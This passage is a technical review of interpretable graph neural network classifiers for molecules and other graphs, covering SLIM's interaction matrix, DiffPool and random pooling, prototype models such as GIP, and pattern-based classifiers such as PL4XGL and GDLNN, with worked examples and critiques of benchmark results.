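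Take two paths of four nodes, A-A-B-B and A-B-A-B, in which each node belongs fully to landmark A or landmark B. Both have $p = (2, 2)$, so the part counts cannot distinguish them. Their interaction matrices can:

$$C_{\text{A-A-B-B}} = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 1 & 2 \end{pmatrix} \qquad C_{\text{A-B-A-B}} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 3 \\ 3 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

An edge between two parts of the same type adds 2 to the diagonal, because the sum counts it once in each direction. An edge between A and B adds 1 to each of the two off-diagonal entries. The second matrix therefore describes three A–B edges and no others. A network with one round of message passing and a suitable sum could also distinguish these paths, but in SLIM's table a person can see what distinguishes them.

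Soft assignment makes the table less accurate. If each node in A-B-A-B gives 0.9 of its weight to its own landmark and 0.1 to the other, each diagonal entry is 0.54 and each off-diagonal entry is 2.46. The table then shows some connection between A and A, although no two A nodes in the graph are connected.

For the experiments, both papers name a normalised version as the classifier's input:

$$\tilde{C}_{kl} = \frac{C_{kl}}{p_k\, p_l}$$

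The normalised entry for landmarks $k$ and $l$ is the chance that two nodes share an edge if we draw the first in proportion to its weight for $k$ and the second in proportion to its weight for $l$. In A-A-B-B, the entry for A and B is 1/4. Dividing by the densities removes most of the information about how much of each part is present. Suppose a third landmark, D, matches nothing in the graph, so every node gives it a weight of only 0.01. Its entry with itself is 0.0006 / 0.0016 = 0.375, which is larger than the entry for the real connection between A and B, even though D is absent.

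### How many landmarks, and how large a part?

With very few landmarks, unlike parts share a type, while with very many the model comes close to exact matching. The 2020 paper argues for a moderate $K$ with a theorem from dictionary learning, the study of how to write data as combinations of a few basic vectors. Suppose each part is a combination of landmarks. The coherence $\mu(U)$ of the landmarks is the largest absolute cosine between any two of them. By a known result, the correct combination is guaranteed to be recoverable only if it uses at most

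$$\tfrac{1}{2}\Big(1 + \frac{1}{\mu(U)}\Big)$$

landmarks. A coherence of 0.2 allows three landmarks, and a coherence of 0.5 allows only one. The theorem gives a lower bound on coherence that rises with $K$:

$$\mu^2(U) \ \ge\ 1 - \frac{c}{K^{1/d}}\Big(\big\lfloor (K/2)^{1/d} \big\rfloor^{-1} + 1\Big)$$

Here $d$ is the dimension of the vectors, and $c$ depends on $d$, the data and the length of the landmarks. The proof uses the idea that landmarks lie closer together as their number grows, so some pair must point in nearly the same direction.

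This only weakly supports any particular number, because SLIM assigns parts to landmarks by distance rather than writing each part as a combination of landmarks. The bound also changes slowly with $K$ when the space has many dimensions. With $d = 28$, raising $K$ from 100 to 1,000 raises $K^{1/d}$ only from 1.18 to 1.28.

Zhang and colleagues varied $K$ from 20 to 1,000 on two sets of molecules, MUTAG and PTC, and found the best accuracy in the middle of the range. A simpler explanation than coherence for the drop at large $K$ is that there is too little data to fit the table. The table is symmetric, so it has $K(K+1)/2$ distinct entries, or 500,500 for $K = 1{,}000$. MUTAG has 188 molecules with about 3,400 atoms in total, which leaves three or four atoms per landmark.

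They also varied the radius of the parts from one to four edges and found that three worked well. The radius was already three in the 2020 appendix because the graphs in these datasets usually have a radius of five to eight edges. A part of this size is much larger than a typical chemical group. In 4-nitroaniline, the part centred on the ring carbon attached to the nitro group contains nine of the ten non-hydrogen atoms.

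### How accurate is SLIM?

The 2022 paper compares SLIM with ten other methods on eight datasets. MUTAG, PTC and NCI1 contain small molecules, PROTEINS and D&D contain proteins, and IMDB-B, IMDB-M and COLLAB contain networks of people who worked together on films or scientific papers. Each dataset comes in ten equal splits. In each of ten rounds, one split served as the test set. Of the remaining graphs, 90% were used for training and 10% for choosing settings such as $K$. The model was then retrained on both sets.

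SLIM had the highest average accuracy on five of the eight datasets. On MUTAG it reached 93.28%, compared with 90.03% for the Graph Isomorphism Network (GIN). On COLLAB it reached 78.22%, compared with 80.21% for GIN and 83.60% for the best method. Zhang and colleagues suspect that SLIM does worse on social networks because their nodes have no features. The Weisfeiler-Lehman kernel, an older method without a neural network, did best on NCI1, with 84.46% against SLIM's 80.53%.

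SLIM's lead on MUTAG is hard to interpret. The dataset has 188 molecules and each test split has 18 or 19, so one molecule changes a split's accuracy by more than five percentage points. The gap between SLIM and GIN is about six molecules in the whole dataset, and the standard deviations across splits are 3.36 points for SLIM and 8.82 for GIN. Xu and colleagues also found that choosing settings with a validation set of only 18 molecules was "extremely unstable". *Position* (2025), a critique of benchmarks in graph learning, gives MUTAG as an example of a dataset too small for reliable comparisons.

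Xu and colleagues reported GIN's accuracy at the training epoch that did best on the validation data, as did Zhang and colleagues in 2020. This makes a model look better than it would on new graphs. The 2022 paper's protocol is stricter, but its results for SLIM on MUTAG, NCI1 and PROTEINS, including the standard deviations, match those from 2020 to two decimal places, so it is unclear which protocol produced them.

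In *A Fair Comparison of Graph Neural Networks for Graph Classification*, Errica, Podda and colleagues (2019) retested GIN and four other models, using separate data for choosing settings and for testing. They also trained a baseline that adds up node features without passing messages along edges. On molecules and proteins, this baseline just counts node types. On social networks, it uses each node's number of neighbours as the feature.

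| Dataset | SLIM | GIN in the SLIM paper | GIN retested by Errica and colleagues | Their baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NCI1 | 80.53 | 79.84 | 80.0 | 69.8 |
| PROTEINS | 77.47 | 75.28 | 73.3 | 75.8 |
| D&D | 79.61 | 77.58 | 75.3 | 78.4 |
| IMDB-B | 77.23 | 75.15 | 71.2 | 70.8 |
| IMDB-M | 53.38 | 52.33 | 48.5 | 49.1 |
| COLLAB | 78.22 | 80.21 | 75.6 | 70.2 |

Small gaps between columns mean little because the tests differ. On PROTEINS and D&D, counting node types was at least as accurate as all five neural networks, and SLIM was less than two points more accurate than counting, so high accuracy on these datasets is not evidence that a model uses connections. On COLLAB, SLIM appears less accurate than GIN, but this may be due to how GIN's figure was selected, since the retested GIN scored lower than SLIM.

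von Moos, Alain and Rieck (2026) later came close to SLIM's accuracy with very simple models. In *Measuring Structure in Graph Benchmark Datasets Using Graph Invariants*, they trained XGBoost, a standard method based on decision trees, on numerical summaries of each graph. Summaries of structure, without node features, gave 79.8% accuracy on COLLAB. Combining such summaries with atom features summed over neighbourhoods gave 80.0% on NCI1. SLIM's accuracy is respectable, but it is not evidence that accurate predictions need explicit parts and connections.

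### Do the connections help?

The 2022 paper tests this more directly by comparing SLIM with a version that receives only the density $p$ (the amount of each type of part).

| Dataset | Part counts only | Interaction matrix |
|---|---|---|
| MUTAG | 84.36 | 93.28 |
| PTC | 58.94 | 74.41 |
| PROTEINS | 71.25 | 77.47 |
| NCI1 | 68.34 | 80.53 |

The paper's main results give 72.41 for SLIM on PTC, so one of the two PTC figures is probably a misprint. The matrix did better on all four datasets, and Zhang and colleagues conclude that modelling the connections is important.

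The gap overstates what the connections contribute, because the version with part counts is a weak baseline. Although SLIM's parts describe whole neighbourhoods, counting them gave lower accuracy than the plain counts of node types that Errica and colleagues used, which reached 69.8% on NCI1 and 75.8% on PROTEINS. With $K = 100$, the classifier also receives 5,050 distinct numbers in the version with connections, compared with only 100 in the version with part counts.

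NCI1, with 4,110 molecules, is the most informative of the four datasets. Edges clearly matter there, since Von Moos and colleagues got 69.7% from summed atom features and 78.5% when they also summed features over neighbourhoods. But the second model comes within about two points of SLIM without explicitly representing connections between parts.

MUTAG is less suitable for this question. In *No Metric to Rule Them All*, Coupette, Wayland and colleagues (2025) trained standard graph neural networks on altered versions of common datasets. On MUTAG, accuracy was statistically indistinguishable from the original when they randomised the edges or joined every node to every other node, although AUROC, another measure of performance, fell. On NCI1, both measures were best with the original edges. Of the seven SLIM datasets they examined, they recommend keeping only NCI1 as a benchmark in its current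 form.

The same technique would test SLIM more fairly. Shuffling the edges before computing the interaction matrix would change only the connections, while keeping the parts and the size of the matrix the same. Neither SLIM paper reports such an experiment.

### Can a person read the classifier?

In an appendix on interpretability, the 2020 paper argues that the entries of the interaction matrix have a "clear physical meaning", so one could tell from the classifier's $K^2$ coefficients which connections between parts are important for the prediction. It adds that a penalty pushing most coefficients to zero would make these connections easier to identify.

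For a linear classifier, the argument is sound and can even be strengthened. If the score is the sum of the entries $C_{kl}$ multiplied by coefficients $\theta_{kl}$, it splits exactly into one contribution per edge:

$$\sum_{k,l} \theta_{kl}\, C_{kl} = \sum_{u,v} A_{uv} \Big( \sum_{k,l} W_{uk}\, \theta_{kl}\, W_{vl} \Big)$$

Suppose the coefficient is −1 for connections between parts of the same type and +1 for connections between A and B. A-A-B-B then scores −2, because its three connections contribute −2, +2 and −2. A-B-A-B scores 6, with +2 from each connection. A linear readout after pooling does not give these contributions for individual connections. Each contribution is a connection's share of the score and does not measure an interaction effect between the two parts.

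The 2020 experiments placed a hidden layer of 64 units between the matrix and the label, so the classifier was not linear. With $K = 100$, the first layer has 640,000 weights, and no single coefficient corresponds to the connection between two landmarks. A nonlinear classifier after pooling causes the same difficulty. The 2022 paper mentions only "a fully connected layer", which would allow the exact split if no hidden layer comes before it.

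Even a linear classifier would have 5,050 distinct coefficients to read, and the data would not determine them. MUTAG has only 188 molecules, so the coefficients could change in at least 4,862 independent directions without changing the score of any molecule in the dataset. Two classifiers could therefore give every one of these molecules the same score but rank the connections differently. NCI1 also has fewer molecules than the table has entries. A penalty on the number of nonzero coefficients would leave fewer to read, but when several entries rise and fall together, it may keep one of them more or less arbitrarily.

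The normalised matrix is even harder to interpret. An entry can be large for a part that is absent from the molecule, as with landmark D, so a large coefficient multiplied by a large entry may not correspond to anything in the molecule. The entries also shrink as graphs grow. The entry for A and B is 0.75 in the path A-B-A-B but 0.44 in an eight-node path with the same alternating pattern, although every A has only Bs as neighbours in both paths.

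The meaning of "connection" is also unclear when parts overlap. In 4-nitroaniline, the part centred on the nitro nitrogen has eight atoms, and the part centred on the neighbouring ring carbon contains those eight plus one more. The entry for these two parts describes an edge between their centres, so it relates two parts that differ by only one atom, rather than the two separate, bonded groups a chemist would expect. The 2020 appendix notes the overlap and mentions a hierarchical version with separate parts as a possible remedy. The experiments kept one part per node, and the appendix gives the justification that more parts offer a better chance of including the useful ones.

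A statement such as "the connection between landmarks 17 and 42 raises the score" explains nothing until someone knows what the two landmarks represent. Zhang and colleagues call interpretation "highly practical" because one can examine a landmark by looking at the parts assigned to it. How well this works depends on whether those parts have something recognisable in common. They may not, because the counts can give a chain and a ring the same description, and the adjacency term can draw unlike parts together. Neither paper measured the faithfulness or plausibility of an explanation, and the 2022 paper leaves working with chemistry experts on interpretation to future work.

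## Can learned clusters and prototype graphs explain a class?

SLIM describes every molecule with the same table, because all graphs share its landmarks. Other classifiers instead shrink each graph by merging its nodes into clusters and keeping the connections between them. Some then compare the smaller graph with prototypes, which are learned typical examples of each class. A prototype could show what a model treats as a typical mutagenic molecule, if the prototype's pieces correspond to something in real molecules.

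### Merging nodes into clusters

Ying, Morris and colleagues (2018), in *Hierarchical Graph Representation Learning with Differentiable Pooling*, introduced DiffPool, which many later methods imitate. One graph neural network computes a vector for each node, and another divides each node's weight among a fixed number of clusters. Let $Z$ hold the node vectors, $A$ the edges, and $S$ the weights, with one row per node and one column per cluster. The smaller graph then has the node vectors and edges

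$$X' = S^{\top} Z, \qquad A' = S^{\top} A\, S$$

DiffPool computes $A'$ with the same formula as SLIM's interaction matrix, but then passes messages along $A'$ as if it were an ordinary graph, and can repeat the merging until a single cluster remains.

If the three clusters of 4-nitroaniline were the nitro group, the ring and the amino group, in that order, the smaller graph would be

$$A' = \begin{pmatrix} 4 & 1 & 0 \\ 1 & 12 & 1 \\ 0 & 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

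Bonds inside a cluster count twice, as in SLIM's table. The other entries show one bond between the nitro group and the ring, one between the ring and the amino group, and none between the nitro and amino groups. A chemist could read this easily.

DiffPool has two extra training losses that encourage neighbouring nodes to share a cluster and each node to belong mostly to one cluster, but neither guarantees that the clusters match chemical groups. As evidence that the clusters are interpretable, Ying and colleagues show pictures of COLLAB graphs, where the clusters follow communities of researchers. They add in a footnote that in some molecule datasets the method pools atoms that are far apart. This happens because atoms with the same features and the same surroundings always get the same weights. In 1,4-dinitrobenzene, a ring with nitro groups on opposite sides, the two groups mirror each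 other, so DiffPool cannot put them in different clusters. Such a cluster is a type of part, like a landmark, rather than a single part.

### Random clusters work about as well

In *Rethinking pooling in graph neural networks* (2020), Mesquita, Souza and Kaski tested whether the choice of clusters affects accuracy. They replaced DiffPool's learned weights with random numbers fixed before training and left the rest of the model unchanged. They also ran Graclus, a standard algorithm that groups neighbouring nodes, on both the original graph and its complement. The complement has edges only where the original has none, so there the algorithm grouped nodes that were not connected in the original. The third method they tested, the graph memory network (GMN), groups nodes by their distance to learned points. They trained every version 20 times. The datasets included SMNIST, which contains handwritten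 digits converted to graphs, and ZINC, where the task is to predict a property of molecules related to solubility.

| Method | NCI1, accuracy | IMDB-B, accuracy | SMNIST, accuracy | ZINC, error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graclus | 80.1 | 69.9 | 94.3 | 0.429 |
| Graclus on the complement | 80.2 | 70.9 | 94.5 | 0.431 |
| DiffPool | 76.9 | 68.5 | 89.6 | 0.459 |
| DiffPool, random (uniform) | 76.8 | 68.7 | 89.4 | 0.457 |
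| GMN | 80.2 | 69.9 | 92.4 | 0.409 |
| GMN, random | 80.2 | 66.8 | 94.0 | 0.400 |
| Mean pooling, no clusters | 79.7 | 71.1 | 95.2 | 0.443 |

The largest loss from random clusters was about three points, for GMN on IMDB-B. On a version of that dataset without duplicate graphs, GMN with random clusters did about two points better than the original GMN.

Mesquita and colleagues attribute the result to the message passing before pooling. Several rounds of it make the node vectors within a graph nearly alike, so it hardly matters which nodes the model merges. With only one round before pooling, accuracy fell on most datasets, and grouping unconnected nodes became harmful. On SMNIST, Graclus then reached 89.1%, while its complement version reached 81.0%. DiffPool's learned clusters still had no clear advantage over random ones (66.6% against 66.4%).

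A classifier's accuracy is therefore no evidence that its clusters are meaningful. The experiment doesn't prove they are meaningless either, because each random version learned from scratch to work with its own clusters. Testing whether a finished model relies on its clusters would require changing the clusters in that model. The similar node vectors are a more direct problem for explanation. If every atom's vector reflects most of the molecule, the importance assigned to a cluster of nitro atoms may have little to do with the nitro group.

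The GMN result is also relevant to SLIM. With one setting, GMN assigns nodes using the same formula as SLIM, and its sharpening loss has the same form as SLIM's. Mesquita and colleagues point out that this loss is lowest when every node's weight is split evenly among all clusters, which is the outcome the loss is meant to prevent.

Later work qualifies the finding. The survey *State of the Art and Potentialities of Graph-level Learning* (2023) describes a later study in which the usefulness of a pooling method depended on the dataset. In *Subgraph Concept Networks*, Magister, Norcliffe and colleagues (2026) added a DiffPool layer to another classifier and trained it on Grid, a synthetic dataset where the label depends on whether a random graph has a small grid attached. Accuracy was 98%, but in the graphs they examined, DiffPool had put nearly all nodes in one cluster. On Grid-House, where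 the model must distinguish graphs with both shapes from graphs with only one, the DiffPool version stayed at 50%, no better than guessing, while mean pooling reached 80%.

### Prototypes as vectors

*ProtGNN* (2021) argues that post hoc methods fail to reveal a model's original reasoning, and builds prototypes into the classifier. The model pools a graph into one vector, compares it with several learned prototype vectors for each class, and uses the similarities to choose the label. Since people can't read a prototype vector, the model also uses Monte Carlo tree search, as SubgraphX does, to find a subgraph of a training graph whose vector is similar to the prototype. A chemist would then see an explanation such as "this molecule resembles that fragment of a mutagenic molecule". *Towards Prototype-Based Self-Explainable Graph Neural Network* (2022) replaces the search with a generator that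 turns learned vectors into graphs.

Either way, the model compares vectors, so the reader has to guess what the two graphs have in common. *AIMing for Standardised Explainability Evaluation in GNNs* (2026) notes that such models have interpretability problems similar to those of prototype networks for images, and that evaluations of their explainability have been very limited.

*Towards Faithful Class-level Self-explainability in Graph Neural Networks by Subgraph Dependencies* evaluates prototypes by masking the similarity scores of those that differ most between classes and measuring the change in the probability of the correct label. For ProtGNN on Mutagenicity, the larger of the two mutagenicity datasets, masking half of the prototypes lowered that probability by only 0.01 percentage points on average. The paper concludes that ProtGNN's prototypes are not effective explanations of a class.

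That conclusion is too strong for this dataset. Keeping only the same half and masking the rest lowered the probability by just 0.09 points, so either half was enough. The prototypes may be redundant, in which case none is necessary even if together they determine the decision. The result is clearer for PGIB, a related model whose classifier also receives the vector of a subgraph selected from the input. On the synthetic dataset BA-LRP, removing PGIB's top prototypes changed almost nothing, while keeping only those prototypes caused a 44-point drop. The paper attributes PGIB's low scores to the additional information from the subgraph vector. On BA-2Motifs, PGIB's accuracy was 54%, close to guessing, so there was little successful classification for its prototypes to explain.

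### How GIP builds and compares prototype graphs

*Unveiling Global Interactive Patterns across Graphs* (Wang and Zheng, 2024) argues that ProtGNN's extra search can bias the explanation. Its method, Global Interactive Pattern learning (GIP), uses prototypes that are graphs from the start. GIP is designed for labels that depend on the connections between large regions of a graph, which may not be visible in any single small fragment.

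GIP first computes node vectors by message passing, and a small network assigns the nodes to $K$ clusters. Two losses guide the assignment. Let $s_k$ be column $k$ of $S$, $n_k$ the total weight of cluster $k$, $N$ the number of nodes, and $D$ the diagonal matrix of each node's number of neighbours. With $L = D - A$, the losses are

$$L_{\text{clu}} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{s_k^{\top} L\, s_k}{s_k^{\top} D\, s_k}, \qquad L_{\text{bal}} = \frac{\sqrt{K}}{N}\sqrt{\sum_{k=1}^{K} n_k^2} - 1$$

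If every node belongs to exactly one cluster, $L_{\text{clu}}$ is the average share of a cluster's edge ends that lead to other clusters. $L_{\text{bal}}$ grows as the clusters become unequal in size, which discourages putting every node in a single cluster. The table gives both losses for three ways of dividing 4-nitroaniline.

| Clusters | $L_{\text{clu}}$ | $L_{\text{bal}}$ |
|---|---|---|
| Nitro group / ring / amino group | 0.45 | 0.17 |
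| Nitro group / nearer half of the ring / other half with the amino group | 0.29 | 0.01 |
| Every atom divided evenly among three clusters | 0 | 0 |

Both losses are lower when the ring is cut in half than when it is split into the parts a chemist would choose. They are lowest when there are no real clusters, the same weakness that Mesquita and colleagues found in GMN's loss. The other training losses may push the model towards something more useful. The clustering losses suit networks of dense communities with few edges between them, but give little reason to expect chemical groups.

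GIP then computes a smaller graph with DiffPool's formulas and removes connections below a threshold. It does this once or several times to produce the coarsened graph.

Each class has a fixed number of prototype graphs. A prototype starts as a table of random node vectors, and a small network computes the strength of the edge between each pair of nodes from their vectors. Training adjusts the vectors and the network, which also changes the prototype's edges.

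To compare a coarsened graph with a prototype, GIP uses a random-walk kernel, a similarity score that counts matching walks. A walk is a sequence of steps along edges, and may revisit nodes. If all nodes have the same feature, the kernel is

$$K(G, P) = \sum_{r=0}^{R} w_r(G)\, w_r(P)$$

where $w_r$ is the number of walks with $r$ steps. With real features, a pair of walks counts for more if their first nodes are similar and their last nodes are similar.

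A path of three nodes has 3 walks of zero steps, 4 of one step and 6 of two steps, while a triangle has 3, 6 and 12. Multiplying the two graphs' counts at each length and adding the products gives the path a similarity of 9 + 16 + 36 = 61 to itself, but 9 + 24 + 72 = 105 to the triangle. The score therefore favours prototypes with many edges, even over an exact copy of the input.

One training loss avoids this by converting the kernel to a distance, which is zero for identical graphs. The loss draws each graph towards the prototypes of its own class and away from those of other classes. Another loss discourages prototypes of the same class from becoming too similar. The final layer, however, receives the unconverted similarities. It computes the score for class $c$ from the coarsened graph $G'$ as

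$$y^c = b_c + \sum_{t} \theta_{ct}\, K(G', P_t)$$

and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Because this layer is linear, a user could see exactly how much each prototype raised or lowered the score.

Wang and Zheng instead explain a single prediction by showing the prototype of the predicted class that is most similar to the graph. That prototype may not contribute the most to the score. If two prototypes have similarities of 5 and 3 and weights of 0.1 and 1, they contribute 0.5 and 3, but the explanation would show the one that contributes 0.5. It would also leave out prototypes of other classes, which can affect the score.

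### What GIP's tests measure

To test GIP on known patterns, Wang and Zheng built two synthetic datasets. Every graph contains 8 to 15 random communities, and its label depends on how they connect. In the 2,000 GraphCycle graphs, the communities either form a cycle or don't. In the 5,000 GraphFive graphs, they form a wheel, grid, tree, ladder or star. The table compares GIP with the best of the other methods on each measure. CAL, GSAT and GIB are self-explainable models that emphasise or select parts of the input, and KerGNN compares the input with small learned graphs.

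| Measure | GIP on GraphCycle | Best other method | GIP on GraphFive | Best other method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation accuracy (%) | 93.47 | 90.16 (SubgraphX) | 79.08 | 80.12 (CAL) |
| Agreement with the known pattern | 0.893 | 0.679 (KerGNN) | 0.802 | 0.751 (GSAT) |
| Classification accuracy (%) | 82.51 | 81.94 (CAL) | 60.40 | 59.71 (GIB) |

These figures are averages of three runs. GIP leads by less than a point in classification accuracy on both datasets. On GraphFive, it leads by 0.051 in agreement, with a standard deviation of 0.133 across GIP's runs.

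"Explanation accuracy" is a trained classifier's confidence when given the explanation as input. High confidence means that the classifier rates the explanation as typical of its class, but not that the explanation is related to the decision on a particular graph. A method that showed the same ideal cycle for every graph labeled "Cycle" could score very well. GIP's prototypes also have an advantage because training pulls them towards the graphs of their class.

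The evaluation measures agreement with the known pattern using a normalised random-walk kernel, the type of score GIP uses to compare graphs. This favours GIP over methods that never optimise such a score. KerGNN, which also uses graph kernels, came second on GraphCycle but fourth on GraphFive, so the choice of kernel probably doesn't account for all of GIP's lead.

The kernel is also poor at telling some shapes apart. For example, suppose a ring and a chain each have ten nodes, all with the same feature. If we count walks of up to two steps and divide by the geometric mean of each graph's similarity to itself, the two graphs have a similarity of 0.999. The methods in the test scored between 0.36 and 0.89, so features, edge weights or a different normalisation must have made the score more sensitive there. Still, a score of 0.893 does not establish that GIP recovered a cycle. The pictures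 of its prototypes are more direct evidence, and according to Wang and Zheng they resemble the intended shapes.

Even if the prototypes matched the true patterns perfectly, this would show only that the explanations are plausible, not that they are faithful. On GraphFive, the prototypes match the true patterns fairly well, but the model mislabels about 40% of the graphs. If it labels a ladder as a grid, the explanation shows a good picture of a grid. The model may have gone wrong earlier, when it merged the wrong nodes, and the prototype would not show that.

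Magister and colleagues later ran GIP on other datasets. It reached 78.4% accuracy on Mutagenicity and 100% on Grid-House, which shows that it can learn a rule that depends on two shapes. These results do not test whether its explanations are faithful.

### Can a prototype be traced back to atoms?

In a given molecule, one can trace a cluster back to atoms by looking up which atoms have a large weight in $S$. After two rounds of merging, multiplying the two tables of weights gives each atom's share in each final cluster. This works well if the weights are close to 0 or 1.

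A GIP prototype has no such table. Its nodes began as random vectors and never belonged to a molecule. The kernel doesn't pair them with particular clusters either, because it adds up walks over all combinations of nodes. One could match a prototype node to the cluster with the closest vector, but that would be an interpretation added afterwards.

A cluster's vector alone may not identify its atoms. Suppose the vector is the sum of the atoms' features, so that it counts carbon, nitrogen and oxygen atoms in that order. The vector (0, 2, 2) could then represent a nitro group and an amino group, or two nitroso groups, each with one nitrogen and one oxygen. Message passing and nonlinear functions usually make the vector harder to decode. ProtGNN's prototypes are easier to read in this respect because the search ends with a real fragment, though the fragment only approximates the vector that the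 classifier uses.

GIP's results on proteins illustrate the difficulty. Wang and Zheng report that the prototypes for enzymes have more and longer loops than those for other proteins, and earlier in the paper they cite a similar biological finding. But a loop in a protein is a stretch of the chain that links more regular structures, whereas a loop in a graph is a closed ring, here made of clusters. The two may be unrelated. Wang and Zheng leave a fuller analysis with domain experts to future work.

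### Newer cluster and prototype models

Magister and colleagues designed the Subgraph Concept Network to make clusters more reliable. Its losses reward clear assignments, connected clusters, the use of all clusters, and similar assignments for similar nodes in different graphs. The model computes one vector and one importance score per cluster, and predicts the label from the list of scores. On the four synthetic datasets, it scored at least 0.89 for cluster use, where 1 is best, compared with 0.25 to 0.50 for DiffPool.

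The clusters still don't explain the label well. Magister and colleagues trained a decision tree to predict the label from the clusters' concept vectors. On House-Colour, where the colour of an attached house shape determines the label, the tree reached 50.4% accuracy. Adding the clusters' importance scores raised this to 98.3%, so the tree relied mostly on the scores rather than on what the clusters contained. In one Grid-House graph, the grid and the house ended up in the same cluster, with an importance of 0.76, while the clusters of the random base scored between 0.55 and 0.74. Magister and colleagues also note that nothing in the design ensures that a higher score means greater importance.

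GraphOracle, the model proposed in *Towards Faithful Class-level Self-explainability in Graph Neural Networks by Subgraph Dependencies*, collects fragments of the training graphs by random walks and classifies a new graph by how similar its vector is to each fragment's vector. On MUTAG, its top fragment for mutagenic molecules contained a nitro group. Masking the top half of the fragments lowered the probability of the correct label by 33 points, and keeping only that half lowered it by less than 0.1. The comparison includes only GraphOracle, ProtGNN and PGIB, with no baseline of randomly chosen fragments. On Mutagenicity, GraphOracle was 76.1% accurate, compared with 81.9% for an ordinary Graph Isomorphism Network.

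GraphOracle ranks fragments by the weights of its last layer, but on both mutagenicity datasets an earlier layer mixes all the similarities. This weakens the ranking because each weight in the last layer then applies to a mixture rather than a single fragment.

*DGPExplainer* (2026) derives prototypes from trained models for graphs that change over time, whereas earlier graph prototype methods covered only static graphs. For molecules, using a real fragment as the prototype makes it traceable to atoms. But a high similarity in GraphOracle does not mean that the molecule contains the fragment, because the model compares two pooled vectors without checking whether the fragment, such as a nitro group, is present.

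## What is gained when every feature is a readable pattern?

A computer can check exactly whether a molecule contains a nitro group by searching it for a nitrogen bonded to two oxygens. GDLNN, the classifier that Jeon and Park proposed in 2025, describes a graph entirely by such checks. Each entry of its feature vector records whether a particular pattern occurs in the graph. Jeon, Park and Oh designed the pattern language in *PL4XGL* (2024) for an earlier classifier, which bases each decision on a single pattern.

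### How a pattern matches a graph

A pattern in this language, called GDL, lists some nodes, the edges between them, and a range of allowed values for each feature. In MUTAG, every atom has one feature, a code that is 0 for carbon, 1 for nitrogen, 2 for oxygen and 3 to 6 for the halogens. A pattern for the nitro group could be:

```
node x <[1, 1]>
node y <[2, 2]>
node z <[2, 2]>
edge (x, y)
edge (x, z)
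```

A graph matches if it has a different node for each of x, y and z, with the required values and edges. Nitromethane has four atoms apart from its hydrogens: a nitrogen bonded to one carbon and two oxygens. It matches with the nitrogen as x and the oxygens as y and z. Acetic acid has four atoms in the same arrangement, but with a carbon in the centre, so nothing can stand for x. GDLNN turns the result into a number:

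$$\sigma(P, G) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if pattern } P \text{ occurs in graph } G \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Unlike a weight for landmark 17, a 1 here has the same definite meaning for every molecule. However, it doesn't distinguish a molecule with one nitro group from one with three. Jeon and Park mention counting the matches as a slower alternative. Even that count needs care, because nitromethane matches the pattern twice, once for each way of assigning its oxygens to y and z.

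The language can only require that something is present, so it cannot express "no nitro group" or "more oxygens than chlorines" (an example from Jeon and colleagues). Ranges also fit atom codes poorly, since the order of the codes has no chemical meaning. A range can cover carbon and nitrogen (0 to 1), but no range covers carbon and oxygen without nitrogen. Other methods use much broader patterns. For example, the 2025 paper *Explainable Graph Representation Learning via Graph Pattern Analysis* uses whole families of graphs, such as paths, trees and cycles.

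### Where the patterns come from

GDLNN mines one pattern from each training graph. The search begins with a pattern that describes the graph completely. At each step, it tries removing a node, removing an edge or widening a range, and keeps the change with the best score. It stops when every possible change would lower the score. For a label $y$, the score is

$$\mathrm{Score}(P, y) = \frac{\text{training graphs with label } y \text{ that match } P}{\text{all training graphs that match } P \; + \; \epsilon}$$

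Without $\epsilon$, this would be the pattern's precision, the share of matching graphs that have the right label. The constant favours patterns that match many graphs over patterns that match only one or two.

Suppose the training set has four molecules with invented labels. Nitromethane and nitroethane are positive, while acetic acid and ethanolamine are negative. Ethanolamine is a chain of four atoms with a nitrogen at one end and an oxygen at the other. The table shows some patterns the search could consider starting from nitromethane, with $\epsilon = 1$ and bond types ignored.

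| Pattern | Positive matches | Negative matches | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nitrogen bonded to a carbon and two oxygens | 2 | 0 | 0.67 |
| Nitrogen bonded to two oxygens | 2 | 0 | 0.67 |
| Nitrogen bonded to an oxygen | 2 | 0 | 0.67 |
| A nitrogen and an oxygen anywhere | 2 | 1 | 0.50 |
| Carbon or nitrogen bonded to an oxygen | 2 | 2 | 0.40 |

The search continues past the nitro group because a nitrogen bonded to a single oxygen scores just as well. It could then also allow a halogen in place of the oxygen, since no training molecule rules that out. This pattern needs the bond only because ethanolamine has a nitrogen and an oxygen that are not bonded to each other. If the search instead kept both oxygens and removed the bonds, it would reach "a nitrogen and two oxygens anywhere", which also scores 0.67. A mined pattern therefore describes what separates the training graphs, which may differ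 from what a chemist would call a group, and it may contain no connections.

A person can read every line of a pattern and still not know why it works. One pattern that contributed a lot to PL4XGL's accuracy on MUTAG has nine atoms, one of which must be carbon while the other eight can be anything. It matches 77% of the mutagenic molecules and none of the non-mutagenic ones. Jeon and colleagues can only "guess" that it captures a key pattern of mutagenic effects.

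### Deciding by one pattern

PL4XGL finds all the patterns that match a graph and assigns the label of the one with the highest score. That pattern also serves as the explanation. To compare it with SubgraphX, Jeon and colleagues convert the pattern to the nodes it matches, on average about 21% of the graph, and measure Fidelity− by changes in the label. PL4XGL scores a perfect zero on every dataset, as a theorem in the paper guarantees.

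Patterns can only specify what must be present, so any pattern that occurs in a piece of a graph also occurs in the whole graph. If no matching pattern outscored the winner in the whole graph, none can do so in the piece. The zero therefore follows from the design and would hold even for a model that gets most labels wrong.

The explanation also establishes only that the pattern is sufficient for the label when nothing else is present. Suppose a model assigns the positive label for "nitrogen bonded to an oxygen", with a score of 0.9, and the negative label for "carbon bonded to an oxygen", with a score of 0.8. It labels acetic acid negative and shows the carbon–oxygen pattern as the explanation. If we attach a nitro group, the label becomes positive although the carbon–oxygen pattern is still there. The model chose the original label because this pattern was present and the higher-scoring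 one was absent, but the explanation leaves out the absence.

### What stays opaque in GDLNN

GDLNN keeps the highest-scoring patterns and feeds their yes/no values to an ordinary neural network. The number of patterns kept can be set from 1% to 100% of the number of training graphs, which is about 35 to 3,470 patterns on Mutagenicity.

A reader can understand each input to the network but not how the network combines them, because in a nonlinear classifier the effect of one pattern can depend on the others. To find out which patterns mattered, Jeon and Park apply LIME, a post hoc method that Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin published in 2016. LIME makes altered copies of an input, records the model's output for each, and fits a simple linear model to the results, giving more weight to copies that resemble the original. The linear model's coefficients serve as importance scores.

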